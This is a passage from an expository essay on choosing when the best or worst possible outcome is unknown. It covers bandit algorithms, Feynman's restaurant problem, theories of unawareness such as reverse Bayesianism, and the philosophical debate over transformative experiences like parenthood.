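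The rule that achieves this applies to someone who knows five fruits and will be offered six new ones. They take the first new fruit if it is better than all five known ones, so it has to beat 0.7. Otherwise, they add it to the five, remove one of the six at random, and compare the next new fruit with the best of the five that remain. They continue until they take one.

Correa and colleagues proved that each comparison works like one with five fresh samples. Each new fruit therefore has a 1 in 6 chance of beating all five, and a fruit that does is worth as much on average as the best of six. The person has a 1 − (5/6)⁶, or about 66.5 percent, chance of stopping at some point, and so gets 66.5 percent of the expected maximum on average.

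For long sequences, no rule with n samples can guarantee more than about 69 percent. A number of samples proportional to n² brings the guarantee as close as the person likes to 74.5 percent, the guarantee for someone who knows the distribution.

These results are useful to someone who doesn't know how good a fruit can be. The rule describes how to search, but its guarantee is a share of an unknown amount, so a person can't use it to decide whether searching is worthwhile. If the best of the coming fruits is worth 0.9 on average, 66.5 percent of that is about 0.60, and the person would do better to keep their 0.7 favourite. If it is worth 10 on average, they should join the search.

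The guarantee also depends on a meaningful zero. Correa and colleagues give the person 0 for taking nothing, and every fruit must be at least as good as that, so the guarantee doesn't cover someone who might take something worse than nothing.

### The range inside an optimistic rule

In the problems so far, a person searches and then keeps one thing. But someone who chooses a fruit to eat every day gets a reward each time, even while still exploring. Statisticians call this kind of repeated choice a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. The person has several options with unknown average rewards, chooses one, sees the reward, and chooses again.

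A common solution is to be optimistic about whatever one has seldom tried. The person gives each option an index,

average reward so far + (M − m) × √(2 ln T / N),

and chooses the option with the highest index. Here m and M are the lowest and highest possible rewards, T is the total number of choices, and N is the number of times they have tried this option. The second part is a margin of error like Hoeffding's. It shrinks as the person gains experience with the option, and it is proportional to the range.

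Suppose the person will make 1,000 choices. They have eaten their favourite 100 times, with an average of 0.7, and a new fruit keeps averaging 0.45. The next table shows how many times they must eat the new fruit before returning to the favourite under the rule.

| Assumed range | Tastings of the new fruit |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 14 |
| 1 | 36 |
| 10 | 88 |
| 100 | 99 |

If the range is set to 0.4, the difference between the best and worst known fruits, the person soon gives up on the new fruit. If it is set to 100, the margin is much larger than both averages, and a person following the rule eats each fruit about equally often.

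*Adaptation to the Range in K-Armed Bandits* (Hadiji and Stoltz, 2020) reports a simulation of what happens when the assumed range of rewards is wrong. Each of the 300 runs had 100,000 choices among ten options, one of which was better on average than the other nine. When the assumed range was far too large, the optimistic rule chose more or less at random. When it was a hundred times too small, the rule explored too little and its losses kept growing in proportion to the number of choices. A range ten times too small had the same effect if rewards varied a lot, but it improved the results if they varied little.

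### The price of not knowing the range

Hadiji and Stoltz measure a strategy by its regret, the amount by which its expected total falls short of always choosing the option with the best average. If the person knows the range of possible rewards, a single strategy can guarantee both that regret grows roughly like √T in the worst case over all possible sets of options, where T is the number of choices, and that it eventually grows only like ln T for any particular set. As T rises from 10,000 to a million, √T rises from 100 to 1,000, while ln T rises from about 9 to about 14.

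Hadiji and Stoltz proved that a person who doesn't know the range can still have the √T guarantee, multiplied by the true range. But the person's regret for a particular set of options will then also grow at least like √T, instead of logarithmically. The person can reduce that growth by accepting a weaker worst-case guarantee. If the worst case grows like T^0.75 (1,000 at 10,000 choices), regret for a particular set can grow like T^0.25 (10 at 10,000 choices). No reasonable strategy can reach ln T. A strategy can come as close to that rate as the person likes, but only by giving up any guarantee for a limited number of choices.

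Their proof also uses a rare reward. Suppose the favourite is worth 0.7 on average and a new fruit 0.45. If the new fruit were instead worth about 500 once in every 1,000 times, its average would rise to 0.95, making it the better choice. But someone who had eaten it 100 times would still have a 90 percent chance of never having had the large reward. To avoid missing such a fruit, the person must keep trying options that seem worse, and each try yields 0.25 less on average than the favourite if there is no rare reward to find. A known maximum limits how large a hidden reward can be, and therefore how rare it can be and still matter. This limits how often the person needs to check.

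Knowing the best possible reward makes the logarithmic rate possible again, even without a lower limit on rewards. Knowing only the lower limit doesn't help. An undiscovered disaster makes an option worse, so someone who already avoids the option loses nothing by not knowing about it, and someone who keeps choosing the option will eventually find out. But someone who has abandoned an option may never discover that it can give a very large reward.

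Hadiji and Stoltz recommend a strategy that first tries every option once. It then favours options with good results, adjusting how strongly it favours them based on the variation it has seen, and occasionally picks one at random. In their simulation it beat the optimistic rule, even when that rule had the correct range. However, none of the test problems included a rare and enormous reward, which is the situation that makes the problem hard.

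The guarantee is also weak over short periods. For two options and 10,000 choices, their formula limits the average loss per choice to about 12 percent of the range. With fewer than about 170 choices, the limit is larger than the largest possible loss. As with the guaranteed share of the maximum, a person who doesn't know the range can't calculate 12 percent of it.

### A new restaurant every night

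Bandit strategies that start by trying every option once don't work when there is always something else to try. *Resolving Feynman's restaurant problem reveals optimal solutions and human strategies* (Christian, Russek and Griffiths, 2026) solves a simple problem of this kind. The problem dates from the late 1970s, when the physicist Richard Feynman had lunch at a Thai restaurant in California with his friend Ralph Leighton, who couldn't decide between his usual ginger chicken and something new. Feynman worked out an answer, but his handwritten notes remained a puzzle for decades.

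In the version that Christian and colleagues use, a person eats out for a fixed number of nights. Each night they go either to a new restaurant or back to the best one so far. One visit reveals exactly how good a restaurant is, and its quality never changes. The person should try new restaurants until they find one above a threshold that falls as the nights run out, and then eat there every remaining night.

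With n nights left, including tonight, Feynman's threshold is √n/(√n + 1) if quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Christian and colleagues also derived thresholds for other distributions. One has a heavy tail with an index of 0.5. Its lowest value is 1, its average is 2, and its threshold is √n + 1, which has no upper limit. Dividing each threshold by the average quality makes them comparable:

| Nights left | Even spread, with a ceiling | Exponential, no ceiling | Heavy tail, no ceiling |
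|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 1.45 | 1.90 | 1.82 |
| 28 | 1.68 | 2.74 | 3.15 |
| 10,000 | 1.98 | 7.36 | 50.5 |

With four weeks left, a restaurant twice as good as the average is more than good enough to stop at if quality is spread evenly, but the person should keep looking in both columns without a ceiling. With thousands of nights left, their standard for stopping should be more than 25 times as high under the heavy tail as under the even spread. The missing information about extreme values therefore matters more to someone with many choices ahead, though they have time to collect some of it.

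These formulas assume that the person knows the distribution. Christian and colleagues tested 2,520 people online. Each person saw 84 sample values, then played one game lasting 7, 14 or 28 nights. In some conditions, the researchers secretly limited the quality of new restaurants for part of the game to see how people behave when they haven't found anything good.

People's thresholds fell in a straight line with the proportion of nights left, instead of following the optimal curve. On the first few nights, people explored more than this line predicts. They still scored nearly as well as the optimal strategy. They were more demanding when quality had no ceiling than when it was evenly spread. But it is unclear whether they treated the heavy tail differently from the exponential one, which is the distinction that matters most when a new option could be far better than any before. One standard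 measure of fit favoured a model with the same thresholds for both, and another slightly favoured a model with different thresholds.

### Two months of food deliveries

In *Exploration in the wild*, Schulz, Bhui and colleagues looked for the same kind of behaviour outside the laboratory. They analysed 1,613,967 orders by 195,333 customers of the food delivery company Deliveroo, an average of about eight each. *Context-dependent choice and evaluation in real-world consumer behavior* describes what appears to be the same data, from February and March 2018, covering 30,552 restaurants in 197 cities. The data include each restaurant's price, average rating from one to five stars, and number of ratings.

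Schulz and colleagues compared the orders with computational models of learning. They found that customers tended to explore options they were more uncertain about, as in the optimistic rule, which ranks options higher both for being good and for being poorly known. Customers also explored more or less depending on the average quality of restaurants in their city, and they used restaurants' features to guess which unfamiliar ones were promising.

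This is good evidence that people explore sensibly when they choose often and the stakes are low. It can't show how they choose when the best possible reward is unknown, because ratings stop at five stars. A customer who has the best meal of their life can give it at most five stars, the same rating they could give an excellent pizza.

*Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* describes an experiment in which participants explored over several choices and got their reward only at the end of a round. They usually preferred the more uncertain options but avoided them when their overall uncertainty was highest. A person who has never tried anything like the options on offer may therefore explore less than the Deliveroo customers did.

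### Losses that end the search

Under all of these rules, the person can recover from a bad result. Weitzman briefly considers a catastrophic accident that ends the search and wipes out all rewards. Suppose tasting the mangosteen, which had a reservation price of 2, also carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an accident. If the accident leaves the gardener with 0, the reservation price falls only to about 1.8. If the accident is a fatal poisoning worth less than about −12, the gardener shouldn't taste the mangosteen at all, so the decision now depends on the lower tail, which had no effect under Pandora's rule.

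The finding that only the upper limit on rewards matters in a bandit problem also depends on people being able to record a disastrous outcome and choose something else next time. If an option could kill them, even trying every option once is too risky.

The bandit rules also require the person to record rewards as numbers on a fixed scale. Hadiji and Stoltz's strategy leads to the same choices if every reward is ten times as large, so the unit doesn't matter. But if a wonderful mangosteen changes how the person later scores apples, the average for apples mixes two scales. Money and clicks on advertisements don't have this problem. The secretary rule is safer when the scale might change because it needs only comparisons.

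These methods don't help with a single choice. The first row of the restaurant table shows that on the last night, the person should try somewhere new only if their best restaurant so far is below the average, whatever the distribution. Someone who will choose only once, such as a patient considering an irreversible operation, is in the same position. They need the expected utility of the new option, which past utilities can't bound without further assumptions.

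## Outcomes that cannot yet be described

A patient considering an irreversible operation can usually name the results they hope for and the ones they fear. They may also suspect that something could happen that nobody has thought of. They can't judge its value by imagining it, because they don't know what to imagine. Several economists have nevertheless built theories in which such an outcome has a utility.

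### One number for everything off the list

*Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) starts with the actions a person could take and the outcomes the person knows about. It then adds one more outcome, "none of the above", which stands for anything the person hasn't thought of. There may turn out to be no such outcome. A state of the world specifies which outcome each action would lead to.

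Their example is a patient choosing between two drugs for the same condition. Doctors have prescribed the old drug for years, while the new one was recently approved. Either drug can succeed or fail, and either might have a long-term side effect that nobody has foreseen. Two drugs with three possible outcomes each give nine states, including four in which both drugs lead to known outcomes and five in which at least one leads to something new.

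Suppose the patient trusts the old drug's record and gives no chance to a surprise from it. Six states are left, with these invented probabilities:

| Old drug | New drug | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 0.50 |
| Succeeds | Fails | 0.20 |
| Fails | Succeeds | 0.10 |
| Fails | Fails | 0.10 |
| Succeeds | Something new | 0.08 |
| Fails | Something new | 0.02 |

If success has utility 1 and failure 0, the old drug's expected utility is 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.08 = 0.78. The new drug's expected utility is 0.60 + 0.10x, where x is the utility of "something new".

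| Utility of the unknown outcome | Expected utility of the new drug | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.10 | Old drug |
| 0 | 0.60 | Old drug |
| 1 | 0.70 | Old drug |
| 1.8 | 0.78 | Either |
| 4 | 1.00 | New drug |

A patient who ignored surprises would take the old drug because it is more likely to succeed. A patient who thought a surprise was exactly as good as a cure would also take the old drug. The patient should take the new drug only if x, the value of the unknown outcome, is more than 1.8, which is well above the value of the best result they know of. The theory allows this. Karni and Vierø interpret a high x as excitement about the unknown and a low x as fear of it.

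### Betting on something nobody can name

An ordinary reference lottery can't measure x because it would have to offer the unknown outcome for certain, or with some agreed probability, and it couldn't deliver that outcome if nothing new turned up. Karni and Vierø require that people can settle every bet once they know the true state. They therefore allow an option to give "whatever new outcome turns up" only in the five states where one does. In the other four, it must give a known outcome.

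This is still enough to measure both the chance of a surprise and its utility. The patient first considers a bet that wins a known prize only if the new drug does something unforeseen. If they value this bet as much as a 10 percent chance of the same prize, their probability of a surprise is 0.10. They then compare prizes that they would receive only after a surprise. If they are indifferent between a certain success and a gamble with a 25 percent chance of the new outcome and a 75 percent chance of failure, the new outcome's utility, x, is 4, as it was for the mangosteen.

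But the person had eaten the mangosteen before making the comparison, whereas the patient has to make it before anyone can say what the prize is. The theory also requires that the patient's answer not depend on what they would get if nothing new turned up.

Karni and Vierø prove that a person who meets all the conditions has exactly one set of probabilities, and a utility scale that includes x and is fixed except for its zero and unit. A patient can meet the conditions whether their x is 4 or −40. The theory is fine for an economist who wants to describe patients' choices, but it is little use to a patient who can't decide between the drugs, because the patient needs x to choose and the theory derives x from their choices.

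A single number also has to represent both a miraculous recovery and a fatal reaction. Grant and Quiggin (2015) separate surprises that are better than every known outcome from those that are worse than every known outcome. But as Karni and Vierø describe that theory, any option that could lead to a good surprise is preferred to every option without surprises, and the person can't say how likely a surprise is, so a patient could not reject an option because its good surprise was too improbable.

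Choices can at least show that somebody suspects their list of possible outcomes is incomplete. Karni and Vierø imagine a patient who would bet that a new drug is more likely to work than the old one, yet takes the old one. This would make no sense if the patient had only success and failure in mind, but it does if they fear an unknown side effect.

### What a discovery changes

Suppose other patients report that the new drug gives them vivid dreams. There are now three known outcomes besides "none of the above", so the nine states become sixteen. The patient can fully describe nine of these instead of four, but the number of states that include an unknown outcome has also risen, from five to seven.

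Bayes' rule moves probability from states that the evidence rules out to those that remain. A discovery adds states, so probability has to move from the old states to the new ones. Karni and Vierø call their rule for this reverse Bayesianism. It reduces the probability of each previously describable state by the same proportion, so the probabilities of those states relative to one another stay the same.

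In the drug example, the first four probabilities were 0.50, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. If the patient now gives vivid dreams a probability of 0.18 and a further surprise 0.10, the four fall to 0.40, 0.16, 0.08 and 0.08. The rule doesn't determine the 0.18 or the 0.10. After a discovery, a person may think that less, more or the same amount remains to be found. Karni and Vierø note that each newly mapped region of the Earth left fewer to explore, whereas discovering the structure of DNA showed biologists how much they still had to learn.

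Steele and Stefánsson reject reverse Bayesianism as a general requirement and argue that almost any change of belief can be rational after a discovery. For example, if researchers find that the drug causes the dreams because it is much more potent than they had thought, the patient also learns something about its chance of success, so the old ratios should change.

Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, offers a looser rule that helps to show where the disagreement lies. Suppose a patient thinks they have disease A with probability 1/2, and B or C with probability 1/4 each. Their doctor explains that C has two variants, which the patient had never heard of, and that tests rule out the second. The patient first divides C's probability between the variants, say 1/8 each, and then applies Bayes' rule, which gives 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C. A is still twice as likely as B, because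 the news ruled out no part of either. But when a discovery splits every possibility the person had previously thought of, Piermont's rule places almost no limits on their new beliefs.

Karni and Vierø left open what the remaining unknown is worth, remarking that this would be straightforward to add. Vierø (2021), in *An intertemporal model of growing awareness*, found it less simple. Her model has many periods, and the number of possible histories grows quickly. With two actions and one known outcome, there are 4 possible histories after one period, 38 after two and 618 after three. If nothing new could turn up, each history would branch four ways each period, giving 4, 16 and 64.

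To keep the mathematics manageable, Vierø assumes that the utility of the unknown never changes, whatever a person discovers. She calls this perhaps her most controversial assumption. A patient who valued the unknown at 4, and then learned that the drug can destroy the liver, would still value the next surprise at 4. She argues that the person knows nothing about how the utilities of unknown outcomes are distributed, so one bad draw need not change their outlook. But someone who knows nothing about a distribution usually has the most to learn from a first draw. Under Vierø's assumption, the patient ignores the only direct evidence they have about what the drug's surprises are like.

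### The chance of another surprise

There are well-developed rules for how likely the next thing is to be new. Schipper studies one that biologists use for discovering species. Suppose someone has sampled T things, and k of these were new when they appeared. The chance that the next one is new is

(αk + θ)/(T + θ),

where θ reflects how strongly the person expected novelty at the start, and α, which is at least 0 and below 1, reflects how much past novelty leads them to expect more.

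A shopper has bought 20 fruits from an importer and found 8 different kinds. With θ = 1 and α = 0, the chance that the next fruit is a new kind is 1/21, or about 5 percent. With α = 0.5, it is 5/21, or about 24 percent. If the 20 fruits had included only 2 kinds, the chance would be the same with α = 0 but would fall to about 10 percent with α = 0.5.

This rule depends on a condition related to exchangeability, that a known kind followed by a new one is as likely as a new kind followed by a known one. Schipper shows which preferences among bets correspond to the rule and how to work out α and θ from those bets. He also proves that the rule satisfies reverse Bayesianism.

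When α is 0 and θ is 1, the chance of something new is 1/(T + 1), a formula that goes back to Augustus De Morgan in 1838. Hill's assumption gives the same figure for the chance of a new best among T + 1 values, but the two events are different, since a new kind of fruit may be mediocre. Schipper's bets pay money when something new appears, so they measure its probability, not its utility. A patient could use such a rule to estimate the 0.10 in the drug example, but not x.

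### Two vaccines with the same description

A person may expect different surprises from different actions. Some surprises can be welcome, such as the side effects of sildenafil, which its makers were testing for another condition before they sold it as Viagra. Vierø (2022), in *Lost in objective translation*, therefore drops the assumption that every unknown outcome has the same utility.

In her example, two COVID-19 vaccines have identical scientific descriptions and differ only in name. A person associates the first with a pleasant surprise and the second with a nasty one. They prefer the first vaccine to no vaccine, and no vaccine to the second. An observer who records both as "vaccine" will conclude that this person irrationally prefers a vaccine to none and none to a vaccine.

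Suppose each vaccine has a 90 percent chance of leaving the person healthy (utility 1), a 5 percent chance of leaving them sick (utility 0) and a 5 percent chance of causing something new. Without a vaccine, the person has an 85 percent chance of staying healthy and nothing new can happen, so the expected utility is 0.85. If the new outcome has a single utility x, both vaccines have an expected utility of 0.90 + 0.05x, so one can't be above 0.85 while the other is below it. If the new outcome instead has utility 2 for the first vaccine and −3 for the second, their expected utilities are 1.00 and 0.75, which matches the person's ranking of the first vaccine above no vaccine and the second below it.

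Vierø's theory lets the utility of an unknown outcome vary with both the action and the state. She also gives a test for whether a person has more than one kind of unknown outcome in mind. An observer looks for two options that lead to the same known outcome in every state but one, and to an unknown outcome in that one. Anyone who strictly prefers one option must expect its unknown outcome to differ from the other's. The observer can't tell from this test how many kinds the person has in mind, because an unknown outcome of intermediate value is worth the same as some mixture of the best and the worst.

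This extra freedom makes the theory more realistic but harder to refute. It also means the patient must find more values for the unknown, possibly one for every drug in every state instead of a single value.

### Zero, or an average of what is familiar

Liu (2021), in *Regret theory under fear of the unknown*, assumes that the unknown outcome has a utility of 0 and attributes this to extreme fear. The utilities of the known outcomes also shrink towards 0 as the unknown becomes more likely.

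But winning nothing has a utility of 0 in this theory too, and losses have negative utilities, so an extremely fearful person would prefer the unknown to losing a small sum. Oddly, the possibility of something unknown also makes a known loss easier to bear, because the shrinking applies to negative utilities too. If it halves every utility, a known loss worth −4 counts as only −2.

Liu also asked 109 students at Guangxi University to make hypothetical choices between pairs of gambles, first with every outcome known and then with "unknown" replacing the outcome of winning or losing nothing. The amounts were in yuan, and a student's living costs were about 1,500 yuan a month. The table shows the share who chose the first gamble in each of three pairs.

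| First gamble or second gamble | All outcomes known | Unknown in the first | Unknown in the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 2,500, or 34% chance of 2,400 | 67% | 45% | 63% |
| 20% chance of 4,000, or 25% chance of 3,000 | 70% | 56% | 48% |
| 20% chance of losing 4,000, or 25% chance of losing 3,000 | 32% | 37% | 54% |

In all three rows, Liu's theory predicts the direction of change correctly when the unknown is in the first gamble and incorrectly when it is in the second. In the second row, for instance, the theory predicts that an unknown outcome will make the second gamble less attractive, but its share rose from 30 to 52 percent. Most of the figures move closer to 50 percent. Students who found the questions confusing and answered more or less at random would produce the same pattern, so these results are poor evidence for any particular value of the unknown.

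Other experiments have tested the assumptions about discovery. Becker and colleagues (2022) studied reverse Bayesianism. Ma and Schipper (2016) tested another of Karni and Vierø's conditions, that a discovery leaves a person's attitude to gambles among the old outcomes unchanged. They could not reject it. Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov (2016) found that people's attitudes to risk did change after being in a situation where they didn't know all the possibilities. Ma and Schipper replied that these participants probably suspected they were still missing something. If so, the experiment may have measured their feelings about the unknown rather than a change in how they treat known risks.

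Bordley (1993), in *A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities for Modelling Unforeseen Events*, bases the utility of an unforeseen event on similar events that the person did foresee. The person ranks the features that affect utility by importance. When something unforeseen happens, they look for foreseen events that share all its features. If there are none, they drop the least important feature and look again until they find a match. They then assign the unforeseen event the average utility of the matching events.

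Suppose the patient had foreseen two side effects on the heart, worth −2 and −4, and one on the skin, worth −0.5. An unforeseen effect on the heart would then count as −3, the average of the two heart effects. This method is sensible for minor variations on familiar problems, but an average can't be higher than the best foreseen event or lower than the worst, so it brings back the cap and the floor. If an event resembles nothing foreseen, Bordley gives it the same utility whatever the person decides, so it doesn't affect the choice. But this is the case in which a new drug might turn out far better or far worse than anything the patient knows.

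### Known payoffs, unknown reasons

Some theories of unawareness do not deal with unknown outcomes. Walker and Dietz (2018), in *A representation result for choice under conscious unawareness*, consider an oil trader who can think of only two things that might move the price, peace or war in the Middle East, and who knows that she is missing most of the reasons it might move. She thinks the price could be anywhere from $70 to $115 a barrel if there is peace, and from $85 to $130 if there is war.

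She also follows a racehorse that is recovering from tendinitis. It will win if it has recovered and lose if it hasn't, so she feels she understands this bet. She would rather have $100 if the horse wins than $100 if oil ends above $110, and she would also rather have $100 if the horse loses than $100 if oil doesn't end above $110. No probabilities fit both preferences, because if the horse is more likely to win than oil is to end above $110, it must be less likely to lose than oil is to end at $110 or below.

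Walker and Dietz explain this as ignorance aversion, a dislike of actions one doesn't understand. In their theory, the person treats uncertainty within each describable state more cautiously than uncertainty about which state will occur. For example, a trader might value an even chance of $0 or $100 at $50 if she understands what it depends on. If she doesn't, she might value it at only $25, by averaging the square roots of the two payoffs to get 5 and then squaring that.

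This is a reasonable account of one of Walker and Dietz's examples, which is greater caution about pouring iron into the sea to absorb carbon dioxide than about building wind farms. But they assume that every payoff lies within a known, limited range. The trader, for example, knows what $130 is worth even though she doesn't know why oil might reach that price.

Models of preference for flexibility have a similar limit. David Kreps began this work in 1979, and Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini extended it in 2001. As Vierø describes them, a person chooses a menu before knowing what they will prefer when they later pick something from it. Suppose a diner is equally likely to want fish or chicken tomorrow, and that the dish they want is worth 1 and the other 0. A restaurant that serves only one of the dishes is worth 0.5 to them, and one that serves both is worth 1. An economist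 can infer from the diner's choices between restaurants which future tastes the diner considers possible.

Like adaptive utility, these models allow for a person who doesn't know their own tastes, but the dishes come from a fixed list. A diner may want to keep their options open for a dish that no cook has invented yet, even though nobody can list it on a menu.

### Whether a rough estimate is good enough

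If a person can give the unknown outcome only a very wide range of utilities, the options that might lead to it get very wide ranges too. Suppose the patient can say only that x is between −10 and 10. The new drug's expected utility, 0.60 + 0.10x, is then anywhere from −0.40 to 1.60. The old drug's 0.78 is inside that range, so the patient can't rank the two drugs. If they are also unsure of the 0.10, the range is even wider. Since almost any action could have consequences that nobody has thought of, it might seem that people can't compare any actions at all.

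Some theories come close to accepting this conclusion. Walker and Dietz criticise models by Sujoy Mukerji and Paolo Ghirardato in which a person has no view about which payoffs are more likely within a describable state. If a 90 percent cut in greenhouse gas emissions and a 30 percent cut could each turn out to be worth almost anything, a policy-maker in such a model has to regard them as equally good. Walker and Dietz find this implausible, because a policy-maker who learned that temperature depends sensitively on greenhouse gases would surely prefer the larger cut, even without knowing everything that might follow.

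Sometimes the unknown also makes no difference to the comparison. Steele and Stefánsson mention a person choosing a pension, who can ignore the possibility of a meteorite that would destroy every investment alike. If both drugs had the same chance of the same surprise, x would add the same amount to each and the patient could leave it out. But in the drug example only the new drug could have a surprising outcome, so x still matters to the comparison.

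Steele and Stefánsson mainly reply that people already reason well with vague possibilities. Someone deciding whether to cycle to work may allow for "some unusual road incident" without listing collisions and attacks by magpies. People also go to film festivals partly to find kinds of film they didn't know existed, and they can still compare going with spending the evening at home. "None of the above" is vaguer than "some unusual road incident", but Steele and Stefánsson think the two differ only in degree.

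They apply this to solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Nobody has tried it on the scale needed to address climate change, and its side effects are mostly unknown. A policy-maker might prefer it in every case they can describe and still reject it because of what they can't describe. Suppose the describable cases have a probability of 95 percent, and in them geoengineering is better than doing nothing by 2 units on average. The policy-maker should reject it if it would be worse than doing nothing by more than 38 units in the remaining 5 percent.

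The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that people can evaluate an experience that is entirely new to them, except by how much they value discovery itself. Steele and Stefánsson interpret Karni and Vierø similarly, taking x to be a general liking or dislike of surprises. They reply that a policy-maker can also consider past surprises. Unforeseen results of major new technologies have often disrupted nature and society, which is a reason to make x negative.

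They also require that if a person expects to become aware of more, and expects nothing else to affect their judgement, their present beliefs should match the average of the beliefs they expect to have afterwards. Steele and Stefánsson discuss a similar rule for preferences. Under that rule, a patient who thinks a surprise is equally likely to prove worth 4 or −3 should now value it at 0.5. A patient who values it at 4 today while expecting to be disappointed would break this rule, but even a patient who follows it is still guessing at the 4 and the −3.

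The decision about geoengineering depends on whether the unknown outcome is worse than −38. A record of unwelcome surprises is a good reason to give that outcome a negative utility, but it is as consistent with −5 as with −500.

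## Evidence from other people and from similar outcomes

Most novel outcomes are new only to the person choosing, though some, such as large-scale geoengineering, are new to everyone. Millions of people have eaten mangosteens, and many more have had children. Someone who hasn't can ask people who have, or look for something familiar that resembles the new outcome. In her 2014 book, *Transformative Experience*, L. A. Paul argued that for some of life's biggest choices, this kind of evidence can't replace having the experience.

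### Paul's argument

Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, introduces the problem by imagining that Dracula offers a person one chance to become a vampire, with no way back. A friend who accepted says he is very happy, but also that nobody can understand the value of being a vampire without becoming one.

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something they could not have learned without it, and personally transformative if it changes their point of view and fundamental preferences. Tasting Vegemite is usually only epistemically transformative, while becoming a parent is often both.

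Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, set out her argument about new knowledge in five steps:

1. Some choices, such as whether to have a child, may lead to an experience of a kind the person has never had.
2. The person can't know in advance what that experience is like.
3. Someone who doesn't know what an experience is like can't rationally judge how much it would be worth to them.
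4. Someone who can't judge the worth of an outcome can't rationally choose between options when one of them leads to it.
5. So the person can't rationally decide whether to have a child.

Paul (2015) argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that neither having a child nor staying childless is a rational choice if it rests on a guess about what having a child would be like.

People also know things about parenthood that don't depend on how it feels, such as what it costs. In *Transformative Experience*, a survey of the debate, Villiger (2024) gives Paul's answer that the unknown value of living as a parent could be so high or so low that these known effects no longer decide the matter. Suppose the known effects are worth −5 and the experience could be worth anything from −50 to 50. Knowing the −5 then gives the person almost no help in deciding what to do.

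Paul's own solution is to choose according to whether one wants to discover what the new life is like, whether it turns out well or badly. Villiger reports that few philosophers accepted this. If an unknown value can outweigh every known one, it can also outweigh the value of discovery. A wish for discovery also doesn't help someone choose between two new careers, since they would discover something in either.

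Dougherty and colleagues point out that the argument, if sound, would also affect decisions that only might lead to parenthood. Someone who accepts a first date has some chance of eventually having a child with that person. To decide about the date, they would need to assign a utility to parenthood, but if the argument were sound, they could not assign one.

### Treating one's own utility as a fact to find out

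Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, replies that people can treat their own utility like any other uncertain fact. In his example, someone who has never tried Vegemite considers a coin bet that wins them a piece of toast with Vegemite on heads and loses them £1 on tails. Pettigrew lists every combination of a coin result and a possible utility function. Within each combination, the person knows what the toast is worth to them, so they only need to assign a probability to each combination.

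This is the same averaging as in adaptive utility, but Pettigrew also suggests where the probabilities could come from. Suppose a survey of a large random sample from a population the person belongs to finds that 70 percent of people place a high utility on being a parent and 30 percent a low one. Without other evidence, the person can reasonably be 70 percent confident that they would place a high utility on it too.

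These percentages alone don't settle the Vegemite bet. Suppose 70 percent of people like Vegemite and losing £1 has a utility of −1. If those who like it value the toast at 3 and the others value it at −4, its expected utility is 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 4 = 0.9. The bet is then worth 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.05, so the person should refuse it. If those who like it value the toast at 4 instead, the bet is worth 0.3 and the person should accept it.

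Pettigrew thinks the possible utilities are easy to list because they are all just numbers. But the person also has to say how probable 4, 40 and −40 are.

Other people's reports can help more than the person's own tastings in finding rare reactions, because someone can read hundreds of reports in an afternoon. It takes about 300 randomly chosen reports to be fairly sure of finding a one-in-a-hundred reaction, the same as the number of tastings. But there is a 97 percent chance that none of those 300 reports will mention a reaction that affects one person in 10,000, and a dangerous allergy could easily be that rare.

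A report is most useful when it describes a choice. Suppose that, among the fruits the person has tried, a friend has the same favourite (worth 1) and least favourite (worth 0), and a reversed lottery shows that a mangosteen is worth 4 to the friend. If the person's tastes turn out to match the friend's, a mangosteen is worth 4 to them too. Their own past utilities could not provide this evidence, because none is above 1.

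### Whether borrowed evidence makes a choice inauthentic

Paul objects to relying on such evidence mainly on grounds of authenticity. She thinks people should make a choice like whether to become a parent by imagining each future from their own point of view, and that someone who relies on statistics about strangers is no longer doing so. She compares relying on those statistics to following a group's values without sharing them.

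Pettigrew answers that a person who consults a survey is trying to learn about themselves. If they learned that everyone in the sample had drastically different utilities from theirs in every other part of life, they would stop relying on the survey. Someone who only wanted to follow the majority would have no reason to stop.

Dougherty and colleagues distinguish imagining an experience for oneself from trying to satisfy one's own preferences. A person can choose based on other people's reports, without imagining the experience, and still be trying to satisfy their own preferences.

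Villiger reports that Paul accepted in 2015 that testimony can sometimes lead to a rational choice, though the choice is then usually inauthentic. Paul also made an exception for cases where science can predict very accurately how good or bad an experience will be. A person can therefore refuse heroin both rationally and authentically without having tried it. These concessions largely settle whether reports can help someone estimate a utility. Choosing inauthentically may be a bad way to live, but it doesn't make the estimate behind the choice less accurate.

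### Knowing the worth without knowing the feeling

Dougherty and colleagues argue that people can judge the worth of an experience without knowing what it is like. For example, people who have never been tortured know that torture is terrible. In another of their examples, a funfair offers a free "Mystery Closet" containing an experience that hardly anyone has had before. Thousands of customers have entered, and all say they greatly valued it. A visitor who knows nothing else about the closet still has an excellent reason to go in.

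People can also learn about an experience by watching others have it. A dog bounding along a beach with its tail wagging is clearly enjoying itself, although no human knows what it is like to be a dog. A new experience may resemble a familiar one. Someone who learns that Vegemite is intensely salty and savoury, and who has always hated such foods, can expect to dislike it. A kindergarten teacher who loves looking after children has some evidence about parenthood.

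These examples are convincing about whether an experience is good or bad, but less so about how good or bad it is. Evidence is also often messier than in the Mystery Closet. Dougherty and colleagues imagine someone who reads that many people consider durian a delicacy while a minority find it disgusting. A pen pal calls it the "king of fruits", and other acquaintances are indifferent to it. The majority could be 51 percent or 90 percent. If liking durian is worth 1 and disliking it −2, its expected utility is −0.47 in the first case and 0.7 in the second. Even the 1 and the −2 are guesses, since nobody can say how much utility there is in eating durian.

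Dougherty and colleagues accept that sparse or conflicting evidence makes precise probabilities hard to justify. But they argue that this difficulty is familiar and also arises for outcomes the person has experienced many times. This is a good reply to Paul, although it does not narrow the person's wide range of possible utilities.

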